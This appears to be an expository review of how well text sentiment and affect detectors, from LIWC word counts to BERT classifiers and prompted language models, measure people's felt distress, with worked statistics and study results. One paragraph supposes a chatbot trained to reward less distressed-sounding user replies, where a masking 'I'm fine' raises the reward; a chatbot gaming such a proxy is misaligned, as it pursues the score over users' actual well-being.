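# How well text sentiment and affect detectors measure felt distress, and what happens when they are optimized

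## What distress detectors read, and what they are taken to show

Sentiment analysis automatically scores emotion in text. A sentiment classifier rates a text as positive, negative or neutral, or assigns it a named emotion such as sadness. An affect detector, now usually a language model with written instructions, checks a conversation for one sign, such as a user turning to a chatbot for comfort. Much of the early work dealt with film and product reviews. To learn how writers are doing, psychologists, clinics and chatbot companies have since applied the same methods to support groups, therapy transcripts and conversations with AI systems.

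*Ethics Sheets for AI Tasks* (2021) lists several different tasks called "emotion recognition": inferring the emotion a speaker is trying to convey, following a speaker's emotions over a longer period, tracking the effect of a health intervention on well-being, and inferring someone's attitude towards a product, film or policy. A program can reliably tell whether a reviewer liked a film and still be a poor guide to the reviewer's state of mind, because a cheerful critic can write a harsh review.

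### One message, four things to measure

Suppose a woman named Ruth has slept badly for three weeks and dreads going to work. A chatbot asks how her week went, and she types "I'm fine, just tired."

Her *felt distress* is the unpleasant state she is in, as she experiences it. Her *expressed distress* is whatever part of that state reaches her words, here a mention of tiredness partly hidden by a reassurance. *Perceived distress* is the distress a reader attributes to her, so it varies by reader. A stranger labeling transcripts would probably see none, while her sister, who knows what Ruth usually means by "fine", might notice it and call her. The *detector's output* is the number or label a program computes from the text, such as "neutral" or 0 on a scale from -2 to +2.

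Felt and expressed distress can differ in either direction. Someone who writes "this traffic is killing me" expresses more distress than he feels. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from 123 people in the United States, asked the writers to label the emotions in their own posts, and then had other people and five language models label the same posts. One writer introduced a pet dove with a smiley and marked the post as love, excitement and optimism. This was among the posts where outside labels matched the writer's worst, because the wording showed so little of those emotions. Many other writers marked "neutral" on posts whose wording showed emotion. The survey asked writers which emotions they believed the post expressed, so even their own labels reflect a mix of feeling and expression, and the researchers concede that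 nobody can check them against the writer's inner state.

Customer service chats show the same gap. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), participants labelled their own emotions and outside annotators labelled them again. Of all the messages that participants tagged as annoyed or annotators tagged as neutral, 11.7 percent had both tags.

Most detectors learn from perceived distress. Developers hire annotators, treat their labels as the right answers, and train or test the software against them. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, distinguish self-report labels, which capture internal experience, from third-party labels, which reflect external perception. A detector that reproduced the annotators' labels perfectly would miss whatever the annotators missed in Ruth's message.

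### From a sentence to a score

The simplest kind of detector still in wide use counts words. The best-known example is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), whose current version has more than 100 dictionaries, each a list of words, word stems and emoticons that its makers associate with a psychological category. The program reports the percentage of a text's words that match each list. In the worked example in LIWC's *How It Works*, a 1,000-word speech with 50 words from the positive-emotion list and 10 from the affiliation list scores 5.0 percent and 1.0 percent. A single word can count toward several categories. *Identification of Emotional Expression With Cancer Survivors* (McDonnell, Owen and Bantum, 2020) gives the example of "cried", which the 2015 version can place under sadness, negative emotion, overall affect, verbs and past focus.

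The sentence "I am not happy" scores 25 percent positive emotion and 0 percent negative, because one of its four words, "happy," is on the positive list and "not" is on no emotion list. Ruth's four-word message gets the same result if "fine" is on the positive list.

LIWC's developers acknowledge that single words can mislead, and their own example is "mad", which LIWC counts as anger even in "he's mad for her". They argue that a really happy person will tend to use other happy words and few angry ones, so such errors matter little in a long text, and they advise scepticism about anything shorter than 25 to 50 words. This is a fair answer to random errors, but it assumes that the writer's other words match the feeling. LIWC would reliably score a hundred pages of Ruth reassuring people as cheerful, however she felt.

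Trained classifiers process the sentence as a whole. Many build on BERT, a neural network that Google released in 2018 and that other researchers adapt to their own tasks. BERT splits a sentence into pieces and turns each piece into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers, 24 in the large version, then adjusts each piece's numbers according to the pieces around it, so "happy" ends up with different numbers in "not happy" than in "very happy". A final step converts the result into a probability for each category.

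The model learns what belongs in each category from people's ratings. The BERT model in *Fine-grained Sentiment Classification using BERT* (2019) learned from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of 11,855 one-sentence film reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes. The treebank's makers cut the sentences into phrases, which gave 215,154 texts, and at least three people rated each text on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. The makers wanted ratings for phrases as well as sentences partly because a method that ignores word order "cannot accurately classify hard examples of negation", as quoted in *Language Representation Models for Fine-Grained Sentiment Classification* (2020). A model with this training should put "I am not happy" under Negative.

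In *The Association of Transformer-based Sentiment Analysis with Symptom Distress and Deterioration*, Faust, Awad and colleagues (2026) used this model on 751 recorded therapy sessions with 94 clients of an online training clinic in California. They gave the five categories the values -2, -1, 0, 1 and 2, scored each utterance by its most probable category, and averaged the scores over the time each person spent speaking. The large BERT model correctly classifies 93.1 percent of whole review sentences as positive or negative. On the five-way choice that produces the -2 to +2 scale, it gets 55.5 percent right, compared with 27 percent for VADER, an older word-based tool.

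Faust and colleagues print a transcript sample that shows how the steps combine. In it, a client describes progress, but the model scores the remark that recent conversations "have really been eye opening" as Negative. It scores two remarks about noticing feelings as Positive, two about reacting less quickly as Neutral, and "there is less overwhelm" as Negative. Weighted by duration, these six utterances, about 42 seconds of speech, average 0.02, which is almost exactly neutral. If the model had scored the two Negative lines as Positive, the average would have been 0.69. Such a model seems able to handle a plain "not", but it evidently misread "less overwhelm", which describes a decrease in something bad. Errors like these may partly cancel over a full session, which is the reason they give for averaging.

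A prompted language model needs no new training examples, only a description of what to look for. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 such descriptions for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. One is for judging whether the user is "actively seeking emotional support or comfort from the AI assistant". Another is for judging whether the user shares personal problems, and it lists personal issues, life events and vulnerabilities as indicators. The software inserts the description into a fixed template with a stretch of the conversation and marks the one message to judge. Under the template's instructions, the model should disregard fiction that the user wants help writing and may answer "no" when a message is too short to judge. The model then answers yes, no or unsure.

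With this set-up, the label for "I am not happy" depends on the question put to the model and on the preceding messages. A model checking for personal problems should answer yes if the sentence follows "How have you been?" and no if it follows "Here is the new logo". A word counter, or a classifier that sees one sentence at a time, gives the same score both times. Context might also help with Ruth if she had mentioned the sleepless nights earlier. Otherwise, the rule for short messages points to "no". The descriptions concern what users do in their messages, so "no" can be correct however much dread a user feels.

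How the software combines these labels also affects the result. In the controlled trial that formed part of the study, Phang and colleagues first screened whole conversations for broad themes such as loneliness or vulnerability, then applied the narrower questions to each message. They counted a conversation as positive if any message was flagged, so longer conversations were more likely to be marked by mistake. If the model wrongly flags one message in 100, a 10-message conversation has a 10 percent chance of a false mark, and a 100-message conversation has a 63 percent chance. To correct for this, the researchers estimated how often a random draw of a fixed number of messages would include a flagged one. With one flagged message in 100 and draws of 10, the conversation's score falls from 1 to 0.1. The pattern across light and heavy users stayed much the same under the correction, though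 the heaviest users scored relatively lower.

### Asking people how they feel

No instrument measures felt distress directly, so researchers check a detector against an independent measure, called a criterion. For feelings, the criterion is nearly always self-report.

The most immediate form of self-report is *experience sampling*, in which a phone prompts the participant several times a day to answer short questions about how she feels right now. Because she answers in the moment, memory is less likely to distort her reports, as *Assessing psychological variables on mobile devices* explains, and the repeated answers let researchers track how one person's feelings change. *In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language* calls the method the current gold standard for measuring emotion in daily life and lists its drawbacks. The interruptions are a burden, bored participants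 answer carelessly, people adjust their answers to look good, and thinking about one's feelings several times a day may change them.

Questionnaires cover a longer period. The PHQ-9, a depression screen common in primary care, has nine items, and respondents rate how often each symptom has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Totals range from 0 to 27, with mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe symptoms starting at 5, 10, 15 and 20, according to *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product*. One item asks about tiredness. *Digital media engagement and its relationship with depression severity* prints a Czech survey's version in English as "I felt tired or had low energy". The message "just tired" is consistent with different totals. If Ruth is tired nearly every day and reports nothing else, she scores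 3, below the mild range. If she also sleeps badly nearly every day, and has felt hopeless and taken little pleasure in things on more than half the days, she scores 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 10, the usual threshold for a closer look.

Therapists often use a longer form, the OQ-45, which was also the criterion in Faust and colleagues' study. Clients answer 45 questions about symptoms, relationships, and performance at work and in other roles, scoring each from 0 to 4. A total of 64 or more out of 180 indicates clinically significant distress, and a change of 14 points or more is larger than measurement error would normally produce. Clients at the clinic filled in the form before each session, so every transcript had a matching distress score.

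### Correlation, sensitivity and specificity

A *correlation* (*r*) measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight-line relationship, on a scale from -1 to 1. For example, five clients might have average sentiment scores of -0.2, -0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. If their OQ-45 distress totals, in the same order, are 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50, then *r* is -1, because distress falls by 10 points with each 0.1 rise in sentiment. If the totals are instead 70, 90, 50, 80 and 60, *r* is -0.30. The client with the lower sentiment score then has the higher distress in six of the ten possible pairs, compared with an average of five by chance.

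The shuffled example is close to the real result. Faust and colleagues found *r* = -0.31 between client sentiment and the total OQ-45 score, and -0.34 between client sentiment and the form's symptom section. Squaring these correlations shows that a linear relationship with sentiment accounts for about 10 to 12 percent of the variation in scores. The signal is real and can be useful over many sessions, but it is weak for guessing which of two clients feels worse.

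Many detectors give a yes or no instead of a number on a scale. *Sensitivity* is then the share of true cases that the detector catches, and *specificity* the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* reports both as 0.85 for the PHQ-9 at a threshold of 10, with a clinical interview as the standard. In the pooled studies behind *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, 10 percent of 44,503 participants had major depression. So in a group of 1,000 with the same mix:

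| | Major depression | No major depression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 of 10 or more | 85 | 135 | 220 |
| PHQ-9 below 10 | 15 | 765 | 780 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 85 of the 220 people over the threshold, or 39 percent, are depressed. This percentage is the *positive predictive value*, the chance that a flagged person is depressed. It falls as the condition gets rarer, even if the test's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

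Low prevalence reduces predictive value even more for emotion words, which are rarer than depression in that group. McDonnell and colleagues compared LIWC with human coders on 165,754 words that 63 women with breast cancer had written in an online support group. The 2015 version had a sensitivity of 0.904 and a specificity of 0.955 for emotion words, but the coders had marked only 1.8 percent of all words as emotional. In 1,000 words, the program would therefore find 16 of the 18 emotion words and wrongly mark 44 of the other 982, so only about 27 percent of the words it marked would be emotion words (a predictive value of 0.270). The 2001 version, with a much smaller dictionary, missed more emotion words (sensitivity 0.858) but had a higher predictive value (0.326). The study used the coders' reading as its standard, so even a perfect result would have shown agreement about what the women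 expressed, not what they felt.

### Who uses the scores, and for what

Research is the largest use by number of publications. LIWC's *Discover The World of Words* reports more than 20,000 scientific articles that used the program. Phang and colleagues ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations without any person reading them. Nobody could classify that many by hand, and an error in one conversation matters little when comparing large groups.

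Clinical monitoring requires more of a sentiment score because it concerns a particular patient. Faust and colleagues point out that the score needs no extra form and has no missing answers. They suggest that it could provide useful information "in the absence of other instruments", and they read it as "a reflection and measurement of the individual's emotional state at that time". Their main evidence is that the therapist's sentiment, unlike the client's, had almost no correlation with the client's distress (-0.02), so the topic under discussion did not seem to be driving the result. They acknowledge as a limitation that the link between the client's sentiment and distress might reflect underlying distress, session content or some third factor. LIWC's makers also infer feeling from words when they write that a person who uses many happy words is "probably feeling happy". Phang and colleagues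 don't go that far, and offer their classifiers as descriptive statistics about conversations, not as precise accounts of single ones. Inferring feeling from a score depends on five premises, which most users of detectors never state.

Crisis flagging is the use with the most at stake for one person. The software watches for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and shows a helpline or alerts someone. Designers tolerate many false alarms because a miss can end in a death. On one test in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), a language model acting as judge had a false-alarm rate of 28.4 percent, and the team's own checking system had a rate of 48.1 percent. That system also blocks replies when it is unsure, and the clinicians who advised the team kept the setting after seeing its drawbacks. Misses are harder to count because clinicians can't find them by reviewing only the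 flagged conversations. For *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations with a mental health chatbot, the researchers therefore drew 600 at random and had clinicians review them without seeing the software's decisions. If such a sample contains no failures, a standard rule puts the upper limit on the true rate at 3 divided by the sample size, or 0.5 percent for 600.

A developer who wants a comforting chatbot can also use the score as a training reward, so that the chatbot learns to prefer replies after which the user's next message scores as less distressed. Ruth's "I'm fine, just tired" would then increase the chatbot's reward.

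## What would make a detector a valid measure of felt distress

Suppose a clinic's software gives Ruth's "I'm fine, just tired" a neutral score, and the clinic concludes that she is coping. The conclusion rests on five premises:

1. What a person feels affects what she writes.
2. The effect is strong compared with the effects of topic, audience and habit.
3. The effect is the same across people and situations, so that the same wording goes with the same feeling whoever is writing.
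4. The detector learned from examples labelled with the author's state, not with a reader's impression of it.
5. The relation between score and feeling still holds once someone acts on the score, for instance by rewarding a chatbot for lowering it.

Few people would deny that feeling affects writing, and Faust and colleagues' finding of lower sentiment in the therapy sessions of more distressed clients supports this. It is less clear how strong the effect is, because word choice also depends on audience and topic. Ruth writes differently to her manager than to her sister, and a person arranging a funeral uses sad words whether or not she is grieving. Topics change from week to week, so their influence partly averages out over a long record, but the influence of a habit like Ruth's does not. The effect of feeling can also differ between people, for example if one person writes "fine" only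 on good days and another writes it every day, or if some people cannot name their feelings.

### Construct validity and benchmark accuracy

Psychologists faced this problem when they tried to test for qualities such as anxiety that nobody can observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called such a quality a construct, meaning "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". In their example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. This correlation shows that the test predicts sweating, but not that it measures proneness to anxiety, because the test might instead measure academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl therefore imagine that scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety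 scale, and have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which such a pattern supports reading the score as a measure of the construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) places convergent and discriminant validity at the core of the original idea. A measure has convergent validity if it correlates with other measures of the same thing, and discriminant validity if it correlates less well with measures of other things. A distress detector's scores should therefore follow people's own reports of distress and have little to do with vocabulary, formality or subject matter. Faust and colleagues' comparison of client and therapist sentiment was a small test of both.

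Developers of AI benchmarks often skip this work. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models, and found that 53.4 percent of the articles offered evidence of construct validity. They divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, and a metric that scores the task. For a distress benchmark, the phenomenon might be distress, the task labelling Reddit posts, and the metric the share of labels that match the annotators'. High accuracy on that metric does not show whether labelling posts is a good stand-in for detecting distress.

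Accuracy of 99 percent on such a benchmark would therefore establish none of the five premises. The benchmark does not record what the writers felt, so it cannot show whether feeling shaped their words, or how strongly. An average over all posts can hide a group of writers for whom the detector is usually wrong. If readers supplied the labels, higher accuracy means closer agreement with readers. The writers also wrote their posts before anyone rewarded a system for changing the scores, so the benchmark does not test whether the detector stays accurate under that optimization.

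Correlations show how much room this leaves. Suppose a detector correlates 0.9 with readers' ratings, and the readers' ratings correlate 0.6 with the authors' own. The limits on the correlation between detector and authors are then

0.9 × 0.6 ± √(1 − 0.9²) × √(1 − 0.6²),

or 0.19 and 0.89. If the detector picks up nothing about the authors beyond what the readers' ratings contain, the value is the product, 0.54. The detector could also do better than the readers it learned from, for example because it averages away their individual quirks. Only data from the authors can settle where in the range it falls.

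### Whose labels a detector learns

The premise about training labels is the easiest to check, because developers describe how they got their labels, and many say that the labels record readers' impressions. *BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025), a collection of nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages, defines its target as "what emotion most people think the speaker might have felt". *Chinchunmei at SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2025), a competition entry, prompts a language model for the emotions "that most people would associate with the speaker's last utterance".

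Combining annotators' ratings moves the target further from what the author felt. In BRIGHTER, annotators rate each emotion from 0 to 3, and the final label includes an emotion only if at least two annotators chose it and the average rating is above 0.5. Suppose five annotators rate Ruth's message for sadness. One of them has a friend like Ruth and gives it a 3, and the other four give it 0. The average is 0.6, which passes, but only one annotator chose sadness, so the final label is "not sad" and a detector trained on the final labels learns nothing from the one correct rating. Muhammad and colleagues do publish the individual ratings, so other researchers can recover that rating.

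They also checked reliability by randomly splitting each text's ratings into two halves and counting how often the halves gave the same label. The halves matched more than 60 percent of the time in every language. This shows that a new set of readers would often reach similar labels, but not that those labels would be right about the author, since readers may all miss the same thing.

The social media posts in Li and colleagues' study allow a direct comparison of readers with authors. For each post, the researchers sought three annotators who shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three who differed in at least two of these. Everyone chose from the same 27 emotions plus "neutral", and the researchers took the majority vote within each group of annotators and among the five language models.

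They report agreement as *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance. If an author marks 20 of 100 posts as sad, and an annotator also marks 20 but only 10 of the same ones, they agree on those 10 and on the 70 that neither marked, or 80 percent of the posts. Two people who each marked a random 20 percent would agree on 68 percent on average (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

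For both people and models, kappa with the authors' labels ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. Anger, love and sadness were near the top, and realization, relief and approval were lowest. The relatively high agreement on sadness is encouraging for distress detectors, though even the best figure is moderate.

The researchers also computed the *F1 score*, which combines precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity), using the author's labels as the standard. In the example of 100 posts, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. Macro F1, the average over all the emotions, was 0.40 for the language models, 0.32 for annotators who resembled the author and 0.28 for the other annotators. The models' advantage came from recall. They found half of the authors' emotions, compared with 29 percent for the similar annotators and 24 percent for the others, while their precision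 was about the same. The models marked 0.1 percent of posts as neutral, while the authors marked 6.3 percent.

Some of the mismatch comes from near-synonyms such as joy and excitement. When Li and colleagues merged the list of emotions into seven broad groups, the scores rose to 0.54, 0.47 and 0.45, but a wide gap remained. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made little practical difference.

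Several features of the study limit what these numbers show. Writers labelled each post only once, so nobody knows whether they would have chosen the same labels a week later, and any inconsistency in their labels limits how high an outsider could score. They also chose which posts to submit, and positive emotions outnumbered negative ones, so there is little evidence on serious distress. Most importantly, the survey asked what each post expressed, so Ruth could honestly mark "I'm fine, just tired" as neutral, and a detector that did the same would be scored as correct while missing her dread. Agreement with felt emotion is therefore probably lower than 0.40. Some of the labels also suggest this. The researchers judged that 9.2 percent of them did not fit the posts, but kept them because a label that doesn't fit the wording may still fit the feeling.

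The tendency to side with readers is not new. Tak and Gratch (2024), in *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective*, used 1,200 short accounts of events that people had written about their own lives. The writers had rated their event on 21 scales, five readers had rated it from the text alone, and GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, did the same. Tak and Gratch measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. Four of the scales show the range:

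| What the scale rates | Writer and average reader | Writer and GPT-4 | Average reader and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How unpleasant the event was | 0.768 | 0.767 | 0.909 |
| How urgent it was | 0.327 | 0.257 | 0.466 |
| How much control the writer had | 0.481 | 0.425 | 0.575 |
| Whether the writer could accept the consequences | 0.116 | 0.118 | 0.081 |

On 20 of the 21 scales, GPT-4 agreed more with the average reader than with the writer. It judged how unpleasant an event had been for the writer well, and about as well as the average reader did. Both were close to chance at judging whether the writer could live with the consequences. This matters for distress because two people can find the same event equally unpleasant while only one of them can live with the consequences.

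Tak and Gratch think the right target depends on the use. A storytelling program can aim for what most people would perceive, but a personal therapy program has to match what the individual feels. They also argue that readers' ratings are more standardized than self-reports and easier to collect without invading privacy. These are reasonable grounds for using readers' ratings to study public opinion, but they don't help a clinic that wants to know how a particular patient feels.

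So premise 4 is false for most of the detectors whose labels are on record. Their scores can still be informative, since readers' impressions carry some information about authors. Faust and colleagues used a model trained on strangers' ratings of film reviews, and its scores still correlated modestly with clients' distress. But a developer cannot cite a detector's training as evidence that its score measures feeling. That evidence has to come from separately comparing the scores with the distress of the people who wrote the texts.

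### Readers who disagree with one another

A detector trained on readers' impressions also depends on who those readers were and which texts they labelled. In *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, Öhman and Koufakou (2026) trained one neural network to label emotions in three ways at once, each learned from a different collection: Reddit comments, film subtitles, and the English part of BRIGHTER. They then ran all three on the same 2,765 texts. The version trained on BRIGHTER flagged 70.8 percent as fearful, and the one trained on Reddit comments flagged 7.6 percent.

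The two versions nonetheless ranked the texts in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.897). Much of the difference in their scores arose because fear labels were more common in one version's training data. Adding a constant to all of one version's scores, on a suitable scale, removes most of this difference without changing the order. A clinic that wants to call its ten most fearful patients might therefore get similar lists from either version, but a clinic that calls everyone above a fixed threshold would call nine times as many patients with one version as with the other.

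For surprise, the versions trained on film subtitles and on BRIGHTER ranked the BRIGHTER texts differently, with a rank correlation of only 0.329, and no constant can correct that. When Öhman and Koufakou compared two sets of tweets from 2016 and 2017, one version scored the 2016 set higher for surprise and the other scored the 2017 set higher. They did not test a "distress" label, but two products that both advertise one may well measure different things. Öhman and Koufakou also warn against using such predictions as psychological assessments of individuals.

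For *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) collected 9,587 judgments by 321 people on 1,198 posts from six Reddit communities, including forums for veterans, mothers and non-binary people. Raters judged the author's distress as none, mild, or moderate and above. Insiders shared the community's identity and knew where the post came from, while outsiders did neither. The two groups' combined ratings agreed only moderately on severity, with a kappa of 0.44. Insiders matched their own community's verdict slightly more often than outsiders did (82.3 against 80.5 percent).

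The researchers then compared language models with the insiders' verdict. The outsiders' errors went about equally in both directions, but those of most models did not:

| Compared with insiders' ratings | Rated distress too high | Rated distress too low |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders (people) | 18% | 19% |
| Olmo-3 | 42% | 4% |
| Ministral-3 | 33% | 7% |
| Qwen3 | 23% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.5% | 9.2% |
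| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.6% | 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 9.6% | 33.7% |

The sample contained extra posts with emotional wording, which probably inflated the overestimates. On a smaller random sample, the overestimates shrank but the models mostly erred in the same direction as before, although GPT-5 leaned slightly low. Telling the smaller open models which community a post came from made them overestimate less and underestimate more.

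All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may err differently. Still, a service that replaced one of them with another could go from raising too many alerts to missing too many cases without any change in its users. The insiders' ratings also can't establish which model was closer to what the people who wrote the posts felt, because nobody asked them. Community members are better placed than strangers to interpret a post, but they are still inferring the writer's feelings from the text.

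### Self-report as the criterion

All of this takes the writer's own account as the standard. The basic reason is that felt distress is by definition an experience, and a person has access to her own experience in a way nobody else does. Heavey, Hurlburt and Lefforge (2012) argue that a scientist's observation of a face cannot replace the person's own grasp of the feeling, because a feeling may influence a facial expression, be influenced by it, or have nothing to do with it. The same reasoning applies to what a person writes.

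Psychologists have often tried to get round self-report with "implicit measures", which infer thoughts and feelings from response times or error rates. Corneille and Gawronski argue in *Self-reports are better measurement instruments than implicit measures* (2024) that self-reports are usually the better option. In a *Reply to ‘Temporal stability in measurements matters only for stable constructs’* (2025), they sum up their case by saying that six supposed advantages of implicit measures lack support, while self-reports have three clear advantages. They were not discussing text analysis, but sentiment scores and response times both require a researcher to infer a feeling from behaviour that was not an answer to a question about it.

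A sceptic could reply that ratings reflect how people use emotion words more than how they feel. Barrett's *Feelings or Words?* tested this in three studies, starting from the finding that some people's reports centre on how pleasant they feel and others' on how worked up they are. She found some link between the ratings and how people understand emotion words, but her results were also consistent with feelings driving the ratings.

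Much of the error in self-reports comes from memory. *Feeling and Thinking about It Are Two Different Things* summarizes a theory by the psychologists Robinson and Clore, in which people use the most specific information they have. Someone reporting a current feeling can draw on the feeling itself. Later she has to reconstruct it, first from remembered details, then from beliefs about how such situations usually feel, and finally from beliefs about what kind of person she is. According to *Depression history and memory bias for specific daily emotions*, people tend to overestimate how strongly they felt past emotions, especially negative ones. A questionnaire about the past two weeks, such as the PHQ-9, could be affected by this bias.

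Experience sampling avoids most recall error, but *When All Else Fails, Listen to the Patient* argues that some error in self-reports cannot be removed because a person has to be both observer and observed. Frequent self-rating may also change how people use the scale, as *Retrospective Ratings of Emotions* notes. The available options matter too. *Framing Subjective Emotion Reports as Dynamic Affective Decisions* describes a rating as a decision about which option best represents the feeling, so if a form has no word for dread, respondents will choose the nearest substitute.

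Some of the disagreement between a detector and a questionnaire therefore comes from error in the questionnaire. Random error in a criterion multiplies the correlation by the square root of the criterion's reliability, which is the share of its variation that is not noise. Suppose that half of the variation in the OQ-45 totals in Faust and colleagues' study were noise, a pessimistic assumption for an established questionnaire. Correcting for it would strengthen the correlation from -0.31 to -0.31 / √0.5, or about -0.44, so allowing for careless answers would not make a weak detector a strong one. Systematic error raises a more serious objection, because people may be more candid in their messages than on a form.

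An employee may tick "not at all" on a questionnaire from her employer's health scheme, and an hour later write to a friend that she can't face another week. The message is plainly the better evidence of her distress. Cronbach and Meehl anticipated such cases when they warned that a criterion may be no more valid than the test it is used to check. In their example, a psychiatrist rates an easygoing patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter. They see no reason to prefer that judgment to a test score just because it is called the criterion.

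They also explain how a test can become more trusted than the criterion it was first checked against, using the thermometer as an example. People first judged temperature by touch, and the first evidence for the mercury thermometer was that it roughly agreed with touch. Mercury then proved more consistent. Observers agreed on the readings, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same point, and eventually a theory of heat explained why mercury expands. By then nobody would have used touch to correct a thermometer. In principle, text scores could come to be trusted over questionnaires in the same way.

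To measure distress better than self-reports do, detectors would need the thermometer's other advantages. Different detectors would have to agree with one another, which Öhman and Koufakou found they often do not. Their scores would have to predict outcomes like sick leave or a return to treatment better than people's own answers do, and a theory would have to explain why. The comparison with the thermometer shows that a detector could do this, but not that any has. Messages, like forms, are also written for an audience, so the employee who played down her misery for her employer may play it up for a sympathetic friend.

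The thermometer comparison has a further limit, because thermometers replaced touch for measuring how hot things are but don't measure how hot people feel. Someone with a fever can shiver in a warm room, and the room's temperature doesn't show that she is wrong to say she feels cold. Felt distress is like feeling cold. It can be reasonable to trust an employee's message over her guarded questionnaire answers, but only as better evidence of what she would say if she could speak freely and find the words.

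Self-report is therefore the right criterion, provided that researchers collect it carefully and do not assume that a familiar questionnaire is valid. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown. To test a detector well, researchers would ask people privately, close to the time of writing, about both their feelings and their text. They would add a second measure, such as a clinical interview, when the message and the answer conflict. If Li and colleagues had also asked writers how they felt while writing the post, their survey would have shown how much of the gap lies between feeling and wording, and how much between wording and reader.

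## How closely text scores follow self-reported feeling

Several research teams have collected people's words and asked the same people how they felt, which is the comparison required to test premises 1 and 2. The correlations they found between text scores and self-reports range from about zero to 0.93. Much of that variation depends on whether they compared the same person at different moments, different people, or a whole population from day to day.

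A result at one of these levels can fail at another. Suppose three clients of a clinic attend two sessions each, and software scores the sentiment of what they say:

| | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Client A | sentiment -0.15, distress 85 | sentiment -0.05, distress 95 |
| Client B | sentiment -0.05, distress 65 | sentiment 0.05, distress 75 |
| Client C | sentiment 0.05, distress 45 | sentiment 0.15, distress 55 |

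Across all six sessions, sentiment and distress correlate at -0.66, and the clinic could correctly rank the three clients' distress by their average sentiment. But in the second session, each client's sentiment rose even though they reported 10 points more distress. An alarm triggered by a fall in a client's sentiment would have missed all three increases in distress.

Researchers call a comparison among clients *between-person* and a comparison of one client at different times *within-person*. A service that chooses whom to screen needs between-person evidence. A clinic that tracks Ruth from week to week needs within-person evidence, as does a developer who rewards a chatbot when her messages become more cheerful.

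### One person from hour to hour

In *The Language of Well-Being*, students at Washington University in St. Louis wore a recorder that captured 30 seconds of sound every nine and a half minutes for about a week. Four times a day they also rated how happy they had been during a particular hour and how much positive and negative emotion they had felt. Assistants transcribed the speech, and the researchers ran LIWC on the transcripts from the three hours around each rating. This produced 1,579 matched moments from 185 students, with an average of 177 words per moment.

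Students did not reliably rate themselves as feeling worse when they used more negative emotion words than usual, and their use of positive emotion words did not reliably track their ratings either. The study sampled enough moments to have at least an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.12 standard deviations.

Other assistants listened to the recordings from the same hours and rated each student's emotions without seeing the student's answers. When they judged an hour to be one standard deviation more positive than usual for a student, the student's own rating was 0.37 standard deviations higher on average. For negative emotion the figure was 0.16. Feelings evidently affected how the students sounded, as premise 1 requires, but the word counts did not detect this. The listeners could hear tone of voice, however, so their ratings do not show how much of the feeling a transcript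 would preserve. The result for negative emotion is also discouraging for distress detectors, because an effect of 0.16 corresponds to less than 3 percent of the variation in a student's reports.

Two cruder signals tracked students' feelings better than the emotion words did. Students felt more positive when they talked more, whatever the topic, with an effect of 0.20. The researchers also had a program sort the transcripts into 30 themes. After they corrected for the number of tests, the only theme still reliably linked to feeling was mathematics, and students felt less positive when they talked about it.

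One problem is that emotion words are often used without expressing emotion. For example, "great" counts as positive even in "a great amount". In one study, three people checked 1,000 uses of LIWC's emotion words and judged that about 30 percent did not convey the intended emotion.

Word counts also can't measure feeling when people are quiet. When the researchers added the hours in which the students had barely spoken, average positive emotion fell from 3.62 to 3.46 on the five-point scale, and negative emotion rose slightly. A detector that needs words therefore over-represents people's better hours, and it could miss Ruth's worst evening if she writes to nobody.

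*The Language of Well-Being* summarizes a study by Kross and colleagues (2018) that collected repeated Facebook posts and mood reports from 311 people. The posts' LIWC scores did not predict how people said they felt around the time of posting, and those reported feelings did not predict the scores. Ratings by judges who read the same posts did correlate with the writers' reports. Because the judges also worked only from text, tone of voice cannot explain the difference. The posts therefore contained some information about feeling that counting emotion words missed.

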